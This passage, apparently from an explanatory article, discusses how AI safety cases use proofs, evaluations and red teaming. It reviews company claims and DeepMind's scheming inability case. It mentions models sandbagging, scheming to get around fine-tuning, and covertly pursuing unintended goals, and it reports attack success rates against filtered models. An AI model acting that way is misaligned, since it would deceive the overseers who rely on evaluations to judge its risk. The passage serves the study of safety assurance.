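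They trained models from 151 random starting points and compared 102 proof strategies. Better explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise, meaning many small, apparently unstructured errors that add up in the proof. These results support the method, but they are not evidence about a model that writes essays or code.

Engineers can prove properties of the software around a model even if they have proved nothing about the model itself. Amazon's Cedar is a language for access rules, such as "this agent may issue refunds of up to £100". Its developers described Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. In 2024 they reported that the proofs had exposed four bugs. Random tests, including comparisons between the Lean description and the Rust code that actually runs, exposed another 21.

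If every refund request goes through Cedar, a safety case can include the claim that the agent cannot issue a £500 refund in one transaction. The claim also depends on the tests that link the Rust code to the proofs. Unless another rule prevents it, the agent could still refund the wrong customer or issue five refunds of £100.

### Why most of the evidence is testing

The main claims in an LLM safety case are about what people could do with the model, such as whether it would help criminals break into a bank. Nobody has a formal specification for these claims. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so every verifier has to use a substitute such as a toxicity classifier. The number of possible outputs also makes verification hard. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible 32-token responses.

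Developers therefore rely on evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method, and on red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. When a task has no agreed correct answer, they often compare the model with an existing system or with people. Lee and colleagues note that most of these baselines never received formal approval. A claim that the model is "no worse than current practice" is informative only if the safety case also states how safe current practice is.

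The result of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Chen and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-3-8B that had a filter for unusual text. Their method succeeded in 88.0% of attempts with 100 steps and 99.3% with 500. When they designed the attack without accounting for the filter, it succeeded in 8.0%. A developer who had run only this weaker attack could have truthfully reported that the system withstood 92% of attempts.

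A failed search also provides little evidence about how rare failures are. Red teamers don't sample their attempts at random from any distribution, so a thousand hours without success doesn't give a probability of failure per hour.

### How to write "none found"

A claim that testers found nothing should describe the search:

*[Number and expertise of testers] spent [hours or attempts] between [dates] trying to get [behaviour] from [model version and safeguards]. They had [access, tools and methods of elicitation]. An attempt counted as a success if [criterion], as judged by [person or program]. They found [number] successes and [number] partial successes.*

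Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, for instance by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or allowing many attempts. If the testers used only simple prompts, a low score may reflect their methods rather than the model's limits. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), so the claim should mention any checks for that.

The budget should include money and computing power as well as time, so that the reader can compare it with what a real attacker would spend.

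### Three company claims

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a claim in 2025 that shows how wording and evidence can differ in scope:

| Company | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Training VaultGemma with differential privacy "prevents the memorization of specific, sensitive details" | A guarantee per sequence, and a test on about a million training samples |
| Anthropic | "No red teamer found a universal jailbreak" in an early version of its classifiers | More than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks |
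| OpenAI | Even after fine-tuning for harmful uses, gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology or cybersecurity | Tests of versions that OpenAI itself had fine-tuned for this purpose |

Google's testers gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from a training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing for small differences. They detected no memorisation, which is how the report words the result. Writing that the training "prevents" memorisation would go beyond both the test and the privacy guarantee, because a sensitive detail can occur in many sequences. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. If the testers had sampled sequences at random, finding no match in a million samples would still be consistent with about 38,000 memorised sequences.

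Anthropic's claim concerns classifiers that block dangerous requests and responses. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic states the testing effort and makes clear that the version was an early one, which refused too many harmless requests for practical use. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version. After about 3,700 hours, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier result was accurate but did not carry over to the newer version.

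OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download and modify, so testing only the original model would have revealed little about the risk. OpenAI therefore trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. These versions performed worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that it had rated below its "High" threshold. This is good evidence about the fine-tuning methods OpenAI tried, but it doesn't cover better methods that others may develop. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The comparison also depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

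### Scope and open doubts in published safety cases

An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. Goemans and colleagues published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks in 2024. Its top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One of its lowest-level claims is that the system did not score above a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a particular set of tasks.

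The test results can establish the lower claim, which has a clear scope. The steps from it to the higher claim are harder to support because they require showing that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the evaluators drew out the system's full ability. The template lists doubts about these steps. For example, serious attacks may never become public, and attackers may have data for improving the model that the evaluators lacked.

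Barrett and colleagues found that seven parts of this argument would each need over 99% confidence. They also estimated how likely eight of the doubts were to be justified, by giving 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini different expert roles and asking them for probabilities over several rounds. Seven doubts received probabilities between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, received 19%.

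When the team repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the method is consistent, but it may still be inaccurate because 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same errors. The ranking may still help a team decide which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues expect a real safety case to resolve or reduce most of these doubts.

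Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The company first argues that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm in this way: the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If both steps are right, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

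Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found several gaps in its scope:

- The case does not define "severe harm".
- It is unclear whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and other software.
- "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
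- Developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the model is supposed to lack, but the case does not state which observations would make it invalid.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claim the safety case needs, which is that the model lacks these abilities in deployment.

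The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, though this falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is at least $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The CrowdStrike case shows that a very harmful change can pass ordinary checks without skilled deception. Both cases were accidents, however, so they don't show that a saboteur would succeed.

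DeepMind had listed several defeaters and concluded that the case would hold for the near future anyway. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable. This gap is serious if the case supported a real decision, but the reviewers could not tell whether it did or was only a research exercise. Their complaints about the case's format carry less weight, because they judged it by Assurance 2.0, a method one of them helped to invent. They also praise DeepMind for being unusually explicit, and attribute the gaps to the state of the field. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk in a similar way.

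A list of defeaters records doubts about the system, but the person who approves a deployment may also misunderstand the safety case. In their study of the fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues therefore ask decision-makers to keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters. The register could complement Defeater Cards, but the team has not yet tested whether it shows how well someone understands a case.

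### The "guaranteed safe AI" debate

Some researchers want proofs to do far more than they do in today's safety cases. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building AI systems with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
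- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome. The verifier could check each proposed action before the system carries it out, so the proof need not explain the whole neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for very capable systems, and that AI could make models and proofs easier to write.

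In August 2024, Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof concerns symbols, not the world. A proof that a system will not help cause an epidemic would need precise measurements of the starting conditions and a model of biology and human behaviour far more accurate than any that exists. Dickson doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon.

Supporters can answer that a world model may include its own uncertainty, and that developers can begin with areas that people already model well. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed this approach with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which began under Dalrymple's direction. But including uncertainty helps only if the model covers the ways harm could happen. If it omits one, the calculated probability of harm can be far too low.

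The strongest progress since 2024 has been in writing proofs, though much of it came from outside this programme. The AI-written proofs about Signal's code support the prediction that AI would make proofs less work to produce. Critics can point out that these proofs required only a description of a processor and a specification of the code, not a model of the wider world.

Bak and Tran's work on aircraft collisions comes closer to the proposal, because it combines a world model (how two aircraft move), a specification (no near-collisions) and a program that checks every case. But the world model made simplifying assumptions, such as perfect sensors. For a chatbot, the world model would have to describe what millions of people do after reading the chatbot's answers.
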